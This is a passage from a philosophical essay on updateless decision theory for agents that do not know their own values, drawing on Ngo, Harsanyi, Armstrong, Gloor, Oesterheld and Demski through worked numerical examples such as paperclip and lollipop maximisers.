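He next suggested that the earlier agent should also choose a rule V, which assigns a utility function to each state of knowledge in a way that makes the functions comparable. The agent would choose the P and V under which its later selves do best by the values that V gives them. He withdrew this suggestion in an edit, saying only that it doesn't work. One reason is that an agent that can choose its later values freely, and is judged by those values, can make the task trivial. In world L it could make both agents want lollipops, which would raise the average from 10 to 20. Or it could give both agents a utility function that assigns a million to every outcome, so it wouldn't matter what they did.

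In the end Ngo had the agent return to an earlier set of preferences, U′, as well as an earlier state of knowledge. U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should change over time, and the earlier agent chooses the P and V that best satisfy U′. The million-point trick now fails unless U′ favours it, because the choice is no longer judged by the agent's later satisfaction.

U′ could then require an agent to change its utility function, which Ngo admitted seemed "kinda wacky". He thought this no stranger than an earlier self telling you to change your policy, since you acquired your values through some process anyway. He also thought that his version moved updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory. He wrote that he had not thought about it much, and that the proposal mainly made him doubt the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

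Petersen (2020) raises the same difficulty in *Machines learning values*, writing that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further background standard. U′ is such a standard. We can trace U′ back to a still earlier set of preferences, but at some point we have to stop at preferences that the agent simply has. Past that point, the agent has no basis for choosing anything.

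The standard may also be unfair to the values it judges. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes agents that hold a probability distribution over possible values and update it as they learn. He calls this value selection because the agent selects the values it will come to have. An agent's existing values can affect how willingly it learns new ones. An earlier agent whose U′ leaned towards paperclips might therefore choose a rule V under which it rarely learned that it wanted lollipops.

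### The replies

Ngo knew of hardly any precedent for an agent that forgets its values as well as its knowledge. He recalled only a brief suggestion by Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, that an updateless agent might go back to a position in which it was "mostly ignorant about the content of my values". An agent that is only mostly ignorant could still have something like U′, since it can use what it still knows about its values to judge the rest.

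One reader replied that the problem disappears if the agent wants to maximise a variable called U, which stands for whatever it turns out to value. Dogs and apples would then matter only as means to U, and the agent might learn that dogs produce a lot of it. The reader added two reservations. Real agents don't deliberate about values in this way, and an agent that did would get "mugged" by worlds in which it cares a lot about things that are easy to make, because it would keep giving up what it actually wants for what it might have wanted.

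Ngo answered that the agent can't observe U, so it needs the rule V to infer its values from its experiences. The reader suggested treating U as one more observation, like a number in the corner of the agent's vision. The reader argued that once someone has specified V, ordinary updateless choice can take V's output as an observation, so the proposal adds nothing new. That approach would suit an agent with rigid values, but not one that builds up its values slowly while its concepts change too.

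But calling all the possible aims "U" doesn't make them comparable. If the agent sees the number 1 when it has one paperclip and 10 when it has ten lollipops, whoever designed the display has already decided that a paperclip is worth as much to an agent that wants paperclips as a lollipop is to an agent that wants lollipops. If the display showed 20 for the paperclip instead, the agent would choose a different policy.

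Ngo used the example of worlds L and P to answer the worry about being mugged. In it, an updateless paperclip maximiser in world L gives up paperclips to benefit the lollipop maximiser, which Ngo thought "basically equivalent" to being mugged by worlds where you care about easy things. But the paperclip maximiser stood to gain paperclips in world P, so it can compare the loss and the gain using its own utility function. An agent mugged by its possible values gives up paperclips for lollipops that it would have wanted if it had been somebody else. To compare those, it needs a rate of exchange between utility functions, which the example doesn't supply.

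Ngo did not think that an agent should accept every such deal. He wrote that if a pain maximiser told you that pain was much easier to create than pleasure in this world and asked for all your resources, it would be nuts to agree. When you know your values, you can see why from the numbers in the paperclip example by replacing lollipops with pain and paperclips with pleasure, and assuming that you dislike each unit of pain as much as you like each unit of pleasure.

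| | Pain is easy | Pleasure is easy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 1 − 10 = −9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| Both make the easy good | −20 | 20 | 0 |

The pact gains you nothing at even odds. The paperclip maximiser benefited from its pact because it didn't mind lollipops. Someone who doesn't know her values can't rely on this calculation, since she might be the pain maximiser. She would need U′ to determine how much satisfying such an aim counts, if at all.

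Ngo also wrote that an agent that sometimes gets mugged need not get mugged everywhere. The reader, unconvinced, replied that anyone who purely maximises expected value has to accept every bet that looks good by her beliefs, including bets on worlds where suffering is hard to produce. She could avoid this by never holding such beliefs, but then her way of forming beliefs would be protecting her when her decision theory should. Both points can be true, since how often she gets mugged depends on her prior.

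Another participant objected that Ngo had misread the theory's purpose. UDT2's developers assumed that an agent has one unchanging preference, separate from its knowledge. An ordinary agent that updates stops caring about the possibilities it has ruled out. Going back to an earlier state of knowledge is a way to preserve the preference the agent had then, so if its present utility function has drifted from that preference, the present function is wrong. On this reading, there is no need to aggregate utility functions, because only one counts.

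Ngo accepted this as history but thought it was misleading to say that "you have your prior and your utility function from the very beginning". The participant granted that this was a simplifying assumption, and that earlier discussions usually left out the further complication of an agent ignorant of its own preferences. The assumption is plainly false for people, since nobody is born with a complete ranking of outcomes and then learns only how to pursue them.

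The same participant recommended going back only to a modestly more ignorant state. An agent with limited time can't work out the best policy from almost no knowledge, and there is a danger of commitment races, in which each party tries to commit itself first so that the others have to give way. A woman who goes back a week may well forget which of two worlds she is in, and so have a reason to make a pact like that of the paperclip maximiser, but she won't forget what she values. Ignorance of values gives her a reason to compromise only if she has to go back much further, and the theory doesn't specify how far.

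### Harsanyi's premises and the earlier agent

U′ plays much the same role as the function v in Harsanyi's proof, which assigned a number to being each person in each social state. Comparing the premises shows what must be added to the decision theory.

| Harsanyi's observer | Agent ignorant of its values |
|---|---|
| Ranks pairs of a social state and a person | U′ must rank pairs of an outcome and a utility function |
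| Ranks lotteries over these pairs by expected utility | U′ must do the same for lotteries over its own pairs |
| Agrees with person i when certain to be i | U′ may disagree with a later utility function |
| Has a chance of 1/n of being each person | Has a prior over the utility functions it may come to have |
| Reaches the same ranking as other observers if all have the same extended preferences | Reaches the same policy as other agents if they share U′ and the prior |
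| Makes a moral judgment | Chooses a policy that the later agent is supposed to carry out |

The main gap is in the first row. Choosing a policy for a paperclip maximiser and a lollipop maximiser together requires an extended preference, in this case between being the paperclip maximiser with one paperclip and being the lollipop maximiser with ten lollipops. Updateless decision theory specifies the standpoint from which the agent chooses, but not what the agent should prefer from that standpoint.

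The expected utility premise also needs a separate defence here. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions describe consistency among many choices, but an agent that settles its whole policy at the start makes only one. Its preferences about all the policies it might have chosen can still meet the conditions. If it violated them, it would handle a long series of separate gambles badly, but this gives it less reason to meet them because it never faces such a series.

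Acceptance makes the largest difference in the mathematics. Suppose U′ satisfies it, so that an earlier agent certain to want paperclips ranks lotteries as the paperclip maximiser would. Then, for each utility function Uⱼ that the agent may come to have,

U′(x, Uⱼ) = aⱼ·Uⱼ(x) + bⱼ

where x is the outcome, aⱼ is the size U′ gives to one unit of Uⱼ, and bⱼ is where it puts the zero. If the agent has a prior probability qⱼ of having Uⱼ, the policy that leads to x is worth

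q₁·[a₁·U₁(x) + b₁] + q₂·[a₂·U₂(x) + b₂] + …

As long as the policy can't affect the probabilities, the bⱼ contribute the same amount to every policy and so don't affect the choice, as with Harsanyi's observer. But Ngo's rule V lets the earlier agent influence which values it will have, so the probabilities depend on its policy and the bⱼ can affect which policy it chooses.

An agent alone in world L has one unit of resources. If it comes to want paperclips, it will make 1, and if it comes to want lollipops, it will make 10. If U′ values each paperclip or lollipop at 1 and adds nothing to either life, the agent should arrange to want lollipops. If U′ instead adds 15 to any life spent wanting paperclips, that life is worth 16 and a life spent wanting lollipops is worth 10, so the agent should arrange to want paperclips, even though it will make 1 paperclip instead of 10 lollipops. Ngo's U′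 includes preferences about how one's values should evolve, which have this effect. Harsanyi's observer faced a similar problem when the number of people could vary.

U′ need not satisfy acceptance. It might give no weight, or negative weight, to satisfying some of the agent's possible later values, on the grounds that they are corrupt. A person who goes back to the preferences she had before an addiction might reasonably do this. But then the policy no longer respects each party's own preferences, and someone with the rejected values would have no reason to regard it as a compromise.

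Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being any of the n people in the society. An agent that doesn't know its own values instead has a prior over all the utility functions it considers possible, including ones that nobody has. If there are infinitely many of them, it can't give each the same positive probability. The prior also covers the pain maximiser's utility function, with whatever probability the agent's theory of how values arise implies.

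The choice of P also depends only on the product of the probability and the scale, so it can't be used to tell them apart. An agent that considers itself twenty times as likely to want paperclips as lollipops, and counts one of each equally, ranks the three policies in world L in the same order as an agent that considers the two equally likely and counts one paperclip as 20 lollipops. Anyone who wants to justify the probability by evidence and the scale by some other argument therefore has to keep the two separate from the start.

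Finally, agents can agree about every fact and still have different versions of U′, which is the problem in Mongin's "Many Impartial Observers". One earlier agent may value a paperclip as much as one lollipop and another may value it as much as twenty, and the two will choose opposite policies for world L. Parties who go back to an earlier state will reach the same compromise only if they start from the same preferences as well as the same knowledge.

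In one respect, the sealed envelope is closer than Ngo's proposal to Harsanyi's argument. The envelope's owner chooses as one of many agents who all exist and can make the same commitment, while Ngo's agent chooses on behalf of its own possible later selves, most of whom will never exist. Under Harsanyi's rule, losses to one person bring gains to another, but an agent that serves values it might have had may be serving values that nobody holds.

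### Uncertainty about what is right

The reader who worried about muggings asked how Ngo's proposal differed from maximising expected value under moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is good or right as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. The resemblance is close, and philosophers have worked it out in detail. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, describe an agent that gives some credence to each of several valuations, such as a utilitarian one and an egalitarian one. A valuation v assigns a value v(a) to each option a, and the agent gives it a probability p(v) of being correct. The most common rule for such an agent ranks options by

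p(v₁)·v₁(a) + p(v₂)·v₂(a) + …

This is the formula for an observer with unequal chances of being different people, except that valuations replace people. Harsanyi used the phrase "moral uncertainties" in 1975. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that Harsanyi's dispute with Rawls over expected utility and maximin can be reread as a dispute about how to decide when one doesn't know which valuation is correct.

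They assume that values are comparable between valuations, which they acknowledge is a strong and debatable assumption. The common rule needs to compare only the sizes of gains and losses, because the probabilities don't depend on the option. This corresponds to an agent whose policy can't change which values it will have. They also side with Sen and Weymark against Harsanyi, so they average values, not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

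Their main example shows that even a committed averager can treat ignorance of values and ignorance of circumstances differently. An agent has equal credence in two risk-averse valuations. On both, a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes worth 4 and 0 is worth only 1, although the average is 2. The agent compares two options. One is sure to lead to an outcome worth 4 on the first valuation and 0 on the second. The other is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both.

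| | Certain outcome, disputed value | Coin toss, agreed values |
|---|---|---|
| First valuation | 4 | 1 |
| Second valuation | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two valuations | 2 | 1 |
| Both valuations applied to the combined uncertainty | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the two valuations makes the disputed option better than the coin toss, because the valuations' risk aversion applies only to the coin toss. Alternatively, the agent can treat both options as an even chance of a value of 4 or 0, and use each valuation to evaluate that prospect. It is worth 1 on either valuation, so the options tie. Dietrich and Jabarian describe two further rules. One ignores risk aversion and gives both options a value of 2. The other applies risk aversion only to uncertainty about values, which makes the coin toss better. All four rules maximise an expected value of some kind.

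For an updateless agent, the disputed option is like not knowing which good it will want, and the coin toss is like not knowing which world it is in. Grant and colleagues made a similar distinction between accidents of birth and life chances. An agent could be cautious about whether it is in world L or world P and neutral about whether it will want paperclips or lollipops, or the reverse, so it needs some reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance alike.

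Dietrich and Jabarian set aside the debate over what normative uncertainty is about, because their formulas don't depend on it. An agent that has learned its own values can't set the debate aside so easily. Someone who becomes certain that one moral theory is correct has learned that the others were mistaken and has no further reason to act on them, whereas someone who learns that she is person 3 hasn't learned that persons 1 and 2 were mistaken about anything. An agent's discovery that it wants paperclips could be like either of these.

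## Whether an agent who knows its values has reason to comply

A paperclip maximiser might accept that an earlier agent, not knowing what it would want, would have chosen a compromise between paperclips and lollipops. But it now knows that it wants paperclips, and any resources it uses for lollipops leave it with fewer paperclips. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2017), Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with reducing suffering, discusses whether an agent in this position should honour the compromise. His example is two brothers sharing a pizza.

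### The brothers and the pizza

The brothers would normally split the pizza in half, but tonight one of them is much hungrier and also likes pizza more. Gloor reasons that chance determined which brother this would be. Before they knew, both would have gained in expectation by agreeing to give the hungrier one more.

Suppose the pizza has eight slices. The hungrier brother gets 3 units of utility from each of his first six slices and none from any after that. The other gets 3 from each of his first two slices and 1 from each additional slice.

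| Slices for the hungrier and the other brother | Hungrier brother | Other brother | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 and 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

A brother with an even chance of being the hungrier one expects 10 from equal shares and 12 from unequal ones. Once he knows that he is the less hungry one, the unequal division leaves him 2 worse off than equal shares would. An updateless brother accepts the loss, even though the two never agreed to divide unequally.

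The example mixes ignorance of circumstances with ignorance of values. Each brother has been hungry on some nights and full on others, so he can compare a slice on one night with a slice on another using his own utility function. He can't do that with a lifelong difference in how much the two of them like pizza. The example is also persuasive because brothers will share more pizzas and can repay each other, which is unrelated to updateless choice.

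Gloor mentions two ways to justify the unequal division. The weaker one is that the brothers could have agreed earlier on a method for such cases, and arguably should have. The stronger one, which he calls more contested, does not depend on any opportunity to commit. He warns that his discussion is probably confused in parts, and he ends up sceptical. Still, he sees a case for committing before finding out which side one is on, because the gains on the lucky side outweigh the losses on the unlucky side.

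### The argument in premises

For an agent that knows its values, the argument has three premises:

1. *Early preference.* Before it knew its values, the agent would have judged a compromise between its possible values to be the best policy.
2. *Follow-through.* A rational agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned its situation, even if it would now do better by abandoning it.
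3. *Values as news.* An agent's values are among the things it learns about its situation.

The agent therefore has a reason to give up some of what it wants for the sake of values it does not hold.

Someone can accept follow-through and still reject the conclusion. For example, an agent might pay Omega after losing the toss because it already wanted money before the toss, but refuse to make a single lollipop because it doesn't regard its desire for paperclips as something it learned. Early preference also requires the common scale, which updateless decision theory doesn't supply. Even with that scale, the other two premises face serious objections.

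### A king who knows he is king

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander states the most common objection in *Cooperation Un-Veiled*. A king can oppress many people, and almost nobody can oppress him. He would have agreed to ban oppression behind a veil of ignorance, but there is no veil, and he knows he is king and wants to continue oppressing people.

Alexander then asks what people who know their positions would agree to. He imagines a hundred men, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can oppress the weaker one. A god enforces every oath, so nobody can cheat, and the only question is who will swear one.

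Suppose the oppressor gains 1 from each act of oppression and the victim loses 3. A man who doesn't know his number expects to be the stronger party in half his meetings. Over a hundred meetings he would gain 50 and lose 150, so he would sign a ban. Once the men know their numbers, Mr. 25 expects to gain 25 and lose 225, so he wants the ban even more. Mr. 90 expects to gain 90 and lose 30, so he refuses. The ban is good for everyone below Mr. 75 and bad for everyone above him.

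Yet Mr. 74 won't sign either. Only stronger men can oppress him, and none of them will be bound by the ban, so he would give up his own opportunities and get no protection. Mr. 73 can predict this, so he refuses too, and so on down to Mr. 2. Even Mr. 99 would like a ban on much worse acts, but the same reasoning defeats it because Mr. 100 has no reason to join. Alexander calls this a stupid result and suspects that some form of cooperation among similar reasoners would avoid it, but he isn't sure which.

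The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain between people who know who they are and what advantages they have. Each wants only their own utility, but may not bargain with anything they gained by making others worse off. This removes the veil of ignorance, but the bargain is still hypothetical. Its terms also depend on what each party brings, so the strong would do better than under Harsanyi's rule of maximizing average utility.

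A defender of updateless choice can reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone was ever behind the veil, since nobody consulted Nesov's agent before the toss either. On this view, Mr. 100 should ask which policy he would have wanted all hundred men to follow if he hadn't known his number, and then do his part.

This reply also requires Mr. 100's restraint to affect how he would have fared as Mr. 1, just as Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. It could if the men reason so similarly that whoever was strongest would have reached the same decision.

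The other assumption concerns which imagined past counts. For almost any act, there is some situation in which committing to it would have been wise. If an eccentric had offered you a thousand dollars last year to wear a green hat every Tuesday from then on, you might well have agreed. Nobody made that offer, and you have no reason to wear the hat. An updateless agent can ignore the hat because its prior gives such offers hardly any probability. So whether the king should comply depends on the probability his prior gives to his having been a peasant. In Nesov's puzzle the fair coin settles the corresponding probability, but no coin toss decided who would be king.

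### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong (2017) objects in *Acausal trade* that the usual case for updateless choice does not extend to values the agent might have had. That case rests on profit. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you may take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one. People who take only the closed box tend to end up richer, so an agent has a motive to become someone who would do so. Likewise, before the toss, an agent that expects to meet Omega has a motive to become one that pays.

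An agent that first hears of Omega's arrangement after the coin has landed tails has no such motive, and Armstrong thinks it should keep its 100 dollars. In a variant, he replaces the coin with the question of whether 17 × 19 equals 323. An agent may briefly not know the answer and could commit itself to paying before working it out, but he thinks it would do better to check the multiplication.

An agent can usually avoid committing itself too late by changing early in life how it makes decisions. But suppose Omega tells you that there was an even chance that someone with radically different values would have been born instead of you. Armstrong writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late," since you could not have committed yourself before you existed, and by the time you existed you had nothing to gain from committing.

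An example illustrates what he is rejecting. An engineer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to build a paperclip maximiser or a lollipop maximiser. Whichever machine is built can make either 10 units of its own good, or 9 units of its own good and 5 of the other.

| Policy of both possible agents | Paperclips on heads | Paperclips on tails | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only one's own good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
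| Make some of the other good | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The coin lands heads, and the engineer builds the paperclip maximiser. If the two agents' decisions are linked, the paperclip maximiser should, by its prior, make the 5 lollipops, because the lollipop maximiser would then have made 5 paperclips on tails. The calculation uses only the paperclip maximiser's own utility function, so nobody has to compare paperclips with lollipops. The agent has to treat its existence as something it learned, but not its values. Armstrong would still tell it to make 10 paperclips, since there are no paperclips on tails for it to gain.

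So he objects mainly to following through on the compromise, and his objection applies even without the values-as-news premise. A defender of the compromise has to hold that a policy can bind an agent that never had a chance to adopt it. Gloor called this stronger view more contested.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing could benefit you if you might be a simulation that someone is running before the real agent exists, or if a large network of agents enforced such deals. And if the worlds in which you never existed are real, and you care about what happens there, a deal with their inhabitants is ordinary trade between agents who can't communicate. This last exception doesn't cover the engineer's case, because the coin landed only one way and the other outcome isn't real.

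Defenders of updateless choice also argue for follow-through on the ground that an updateless agent, unlike a causal one, has no wish to change itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Understanding Trust*. They assume that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so that nobody rewards or punishes it for how it thinks. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, there is then an equally valuable one that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. So an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

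Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later self whose decision it can't foresee. They prove a second theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that such agents never get stuck failing to coordinate with themselves.

Neither theorem supports the compromise directly. Both take the prior and the utility function as given, so they don't cover an agent that might have had a different utility function. Stability doesn't favor complying or refusing either, since an agent that does one or the other can be content with how it decides. Armstrong points out that an agent that refused the deal with its possible alternatives would never afterwards want to change its mind, because it has nothing to gain.

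Demski and colleagues remark in a footnote that one can think of updateless choice as applying utilitarian welfare maximisation to one's possible selves. This amounts to expected utility when all the possible selves want money, and to Harsanyi's formula when they want different things.

### The prior and the moment of commitment

Even agents who agree to honour early policies have to decide how early those policies must be. An example about cake in Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* shows how much can depend on a single day.

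Two agents know their own tastes: agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will control part of a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which flavour. Each agent can send one amount of cake to himself or a 20 percent larger amount to the other. They can't communicate, but they reason in the same way.

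Suppose the smaller amount is 1, and each agent gets a utility of 2 from a unit of his favourite flavour and 1 from a unit of the other. The table lists agent 1's utility first.

| Policy | If strawberry | If vanilla | Expected utility for each at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to himself | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
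| All cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more | 4.4 and 0 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 |

On the first day, both agents prefer to send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. The next day they learn that the machine makes vanilla cake, which agent 2 likes more. The policy now leaves agent 1 with nothing, though he could have had 1 by ignoring it. Oesterheld suggests that if they choose their compromise only now, it is more natural to give agent 1 double weight, and then each sends cake to the other. He concludes that they should commit on the first day.

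Both agents want a fair compromise, and both know their own values. Yet they would agree to different terms on the two days, and agent 1 would prefer the second day's terms while agent 2 would prefer the first day's. The terms depend on the prior as much as on the day. Agent 1 prefers the third policy to the second only if the chance of strawberry is above 37.5 percent, and agent 2 does only if the chance of vanilla is above 37.5 percent. If they had thought on the first day that vanilla was 80 percent likely, agent 1 would have expected 0.88 from the third policy and 1.44 from the second, so he would not have agreed to the third.

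Gloor's main doubt is that real people are never in a true original position, like that of the first day. Even someone who has hardly thought about other people's values probably has a rough idea whether hers would gain from an updateless compromise, and this is enough to undermine the case for committing. If she commits because she suspects her values would gain, she can't expect people without that suspicion to commit as well. Her decision is then no longer linked to theirs, and that link was what made committing worthwhile.

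One could go back further, to what Gloor calls a "logical prior" over how much anyone can benefit each set of values. In this state, one wouldn't know even what follows from what one knows. Gloor calls this an extreme view and admits that he doesn't understand it. There are many states between that one and the present, because an agent can refuse to update on some facts while updating on others. The further back it goes, the more knowledge it gives up, including knowledge that would improve the policy. Gloor tentatively recommends committing to keep whichever past commitments turn out, on reflection, to have been rational, and leaving the question of which ones those are for later.

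An early agent may also lack concepts that it needs. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post motivated by the worry that AI systems will rush into bad commitments, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. She expects him to swerve if he foresees that she won't, so she commits to keep going. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be a madman who never swerves.

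Suppose that Alice gets 1 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. Driving straight on was the better policy if the chance of a madman was below 2/11, or about 18 percent. But she had never given the madman any probability. In the post's terms, she is closed-minded if she sticks to her plan anyway. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have considered a madman as likely as a predictor, she swerves.

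Others can exploit an open-minded agent. A sane driver who foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of madmen can keep going just to make her think of them. The post describes a variant that does not revise its policy when revising would let others exploit it. But the post favours the version that always revises, because an agent that does not revise follows a policy it now considers bad.

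The post leaves open whether agents should be open-minded about their values, and the answer matters a great deal for a compromise between possible values. Suppose an agent has divided its efforts among all the aims it can imagine, and somebody then describes a new one. If the agent is closed-minded, the new aim gets nothing, just because the agent hadn't thought of it earlier. If it is open-minded, the new aim gets a share and the others get less, so anyone who can invent a plausible aim can make a claim on the agent's resources. A prior that gave invented aims little probability would limit such claims, but the agent would need a principled way to choose it, and the post takes the method of choosing priors as given.

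### What "mine" refers to

The king's desire for his *own* comfort complicates his case further. Wei Dai notes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that indexical values like this are not reflectively consistent, so an agent who has them would want to change them.

Suppose Alice cares only about her own comfort, and tonight someone will make an exact copy of her. Tomorrow each Alice can take 1 unit of comfort for herself or give 3 units to the other. Tonight she would like both to give, since whichever one she wakes up as will have 3 units instead of 1. Tomorrow each will prefer to take, because the other's comfort is no longer hers. Alice's aim is "my comfort" on both days, but the words refer to different people. If she could, she would change her values tonight so that both Alices give tomorrow.

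Updateless decision theory assumes that agents have no such values, so to apply it we have to restate the king's aim without the word "my". There are two obvious ways to do this.

A ruler might want one particular man, identified by his parents and date of birth, to live comfortably. A policy of restraint then serves that aim only in the possibilities in which this man is a peasant, for instance because a rebellion overthrew his family. That gives the ruler a reason to show some mercy, but only as much as he would have for buying insurance against a rebellion. He can have this reason without knowing anything about his subjects' values.

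Alternatively, he might want comfort for whoever he could have been. If he could equally well have been anyone, this is the average comfort of everybody in the kingdom. A king with this aim has a reason to stop oppressing people, but he already cares about them as much as about himself, so he doesn't need decision theory to reach that conclusion. Whether updateless choice requires selfish people to compromise therefore depends on how they translate "mine", and the theory doesn't determine which translation is right. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't care who makes or owns the paperclips.

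### Agents that decide alike

Oesterheld's own argument for compromise instead starts from an agent that knows its values, and it doesn't require the agent to imagine having had different ones.

He adapts an experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, who called the underlying idea superrationality. Twenty people get the same letter. Each can reply "C", which gives every other participant 2 dollars, or "D", which gives the sender 5 dollars. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money. If everyone replies C, each gets 38 dollars, and if everyone replies D, each gets 5. Whatever the others do, a participant gets 5 dollars more by replying D. But the participants also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about such puzzles. A participant who decides on C then has reason to expect that more of the others will too.

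The link doesn't need to be very strong. If her replying C raises the probability that each of the others does so by r, she expects to gain 19 × 2 × r dollars and gives up 5. Replying C is worthwhile if r is above about 13 percent. With a thousand participants, an r of about a quarter of one percent would be enough.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe so large that it contains many distant civilisations, some of whose members reason about decisions as we do but have different values. Someone who cares only about suffering may live where little suffering remains, and may be able to do far more for agents who value art or knowledge than for her own cause. An art lover elsewhere may be surrounded by interesting things and by suffering that would be easy to relieve. Neither can influence or even observe the other, but if they reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence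 that the art lover will help too. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

The agent gains by its own present values, so the argument does not require it to follow through on an earlier choice or to treat its values as something it learned. The argument does require that the other agents exist, that they care about what happens where the agent is, that the agent has some idea of what they want, and that their decisions are linked to its own even though their values differ. The agents it helps need not be able to help it in return, because its decisions may be correlated with those of others who can.

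Many people will deny that one's own choice is a reason to expect others to choose the same way when it doesn't cause them to. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, published in 2014, about 30 percent of philosophers would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent only the closed one. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, but he thinks the links between people on Earth are usually too weak for the argument to apply, so he turns to distant civilisations. A causal agent that bound itself in advance would gain only from cooperating with copies made of it afterwards. CLR's *Overview* lists work on the idea up to 2025 under its newer name, evidential cooperation in large worlds, and notes that it is not among the group's current research priorities.

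Updateless choice still plays a part in Oesterheld's argument. In another version of the letter game, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will reply D. Her own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so she replies D. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, they all reason this way and get 5 dollars or slightly more. If she and people like her had committed to C beforehand, the postal worker would probably have had better news. Oesterheld therefore recommends committing before one learns such things. To keep the commitment, the participant has to set aside news about other people's choices, but she still wants money for herself throughout.

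Gloor warns that agents easily deceive themselves about which rule they share with others. He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most people share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few people share. Straightforwardists may decide that a crude rule, such as doing whatever benefits the most value systems, is good enough. Complicatedists may prefer to take extra care that nobody loses out. Each group supposes that everyone else will adopt its rule, but it chose that rule because of its own position, and agents in other positions don't have that reason. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing". He proposes choosing a rule that benefits both groups equally in expectation, taking into account how common and how powerful they are.

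So self-knowledge is a problem for Oesterheld's compromise as well as for Gloor's updateless one. The problem is smaller for Oesterheld's, because the Complicatedists still gain from any rule that gives them a fair share of other agents' efforts. Under an updateless compromise, they might have to comply even though they know they will lose overall.

### What each concession requires

The arguments support different concessions, and an agent can accept some of them without the rest.

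| Concession by a paperclip maximiser | What the agent must accept |
|---|---|
| It helps a lollipop maximiser that exists elsewhere and faces a similar choice | Its decision is evidence about the other agent's decision |
| It is in world L and helps a lollipop maximiser that would have repaid it in world P | Updateless choice, and a link between the two decisions |
| It makes lollipops because a coin toss could have produced a lollipop maximiser in its place | The same, and that its own existence is news |
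| It makes lollipops because it might have wanted lollipops itself | Updateless choice, that its values are news, and a common scale for utilities |

An agent that updates on everything it learns can make only the first of these concessions. In the first three, an agent can count paperclips to check whether it gains, although in two of them some of the paperclips are in a world that turned out not to exist. In the last, the agent may end up with fewer paperclips in every possible world, and it complies only if it gives some weight to how satisfied it would be as a different agent.

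The arguments also differ in whose values the agent has to consider. Oesterheld's agent can ignore aims that nobody holds, and Gloor's practical proposal includes only value systems we can observe on Earth. An agent that treats its own values as new information can't restrict itself in this way.

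## Which weights follow from adding utilities up

An agent that makes lollipops because it might have wanted them still has to decide how much lollipops count. If its earlier preferences U′ agree with each possible utility function about lotteries, it maximises a weighted sum behind the veil. The weight on each utility function Uⱼ is the prior probability qⱼ of having it, multiplied by a conversion factor aⱼ, the value that U′ gives to one of its units:

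wⱼ = qⱼ × aⱼ

### Probability and conversion factor

Being behind the veil of ignorance gives an agent only the probability that it has each set of values. If an engineer flips a coin to decide which maximiser to build, the agent can correct those probabilities when it learns that the coin is biased, but such evidence wouldn't correct the factors for converting between the maximisers' utility scales.

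| Chance of wanting paperclips | Lollipops that one paperclip is worth | Weight on paperclips to weight on lollipops |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 20 to 1 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 to 1 |
| 1/21 | 20 | 1 to 1 |

Three of the four rows give the same weights, and so the same policy in every situation. Equal probabilities give equal weights only if one paperclip counts as much as one lollipop. With unequal probabilities, the weights are equal only if the conversion factors cancel the difference.

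A plain sum is also easy to exploit, because each party's units are arbitrary. Pivato (2007) points out in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that people could manipulate it by announcing rescaled versions of their utility functions.

So the agent needs to get the conversion factors from somewhere else, even if it sets aside Sen and Weymark's doubts about whether utility measures well-being. The choice of factors matters, since Roemer found that one way of making comparisons moved resources from disabled to able people.

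### Puppies and rainbows

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a case in which the conversion factor determines what an updateless machine does with what it learns about human values. The designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and consider them equally likely. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth 0. If humans value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to produce in quantity, and a universe full of rainbows is worth 0. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine can tell which hypothesis is true.

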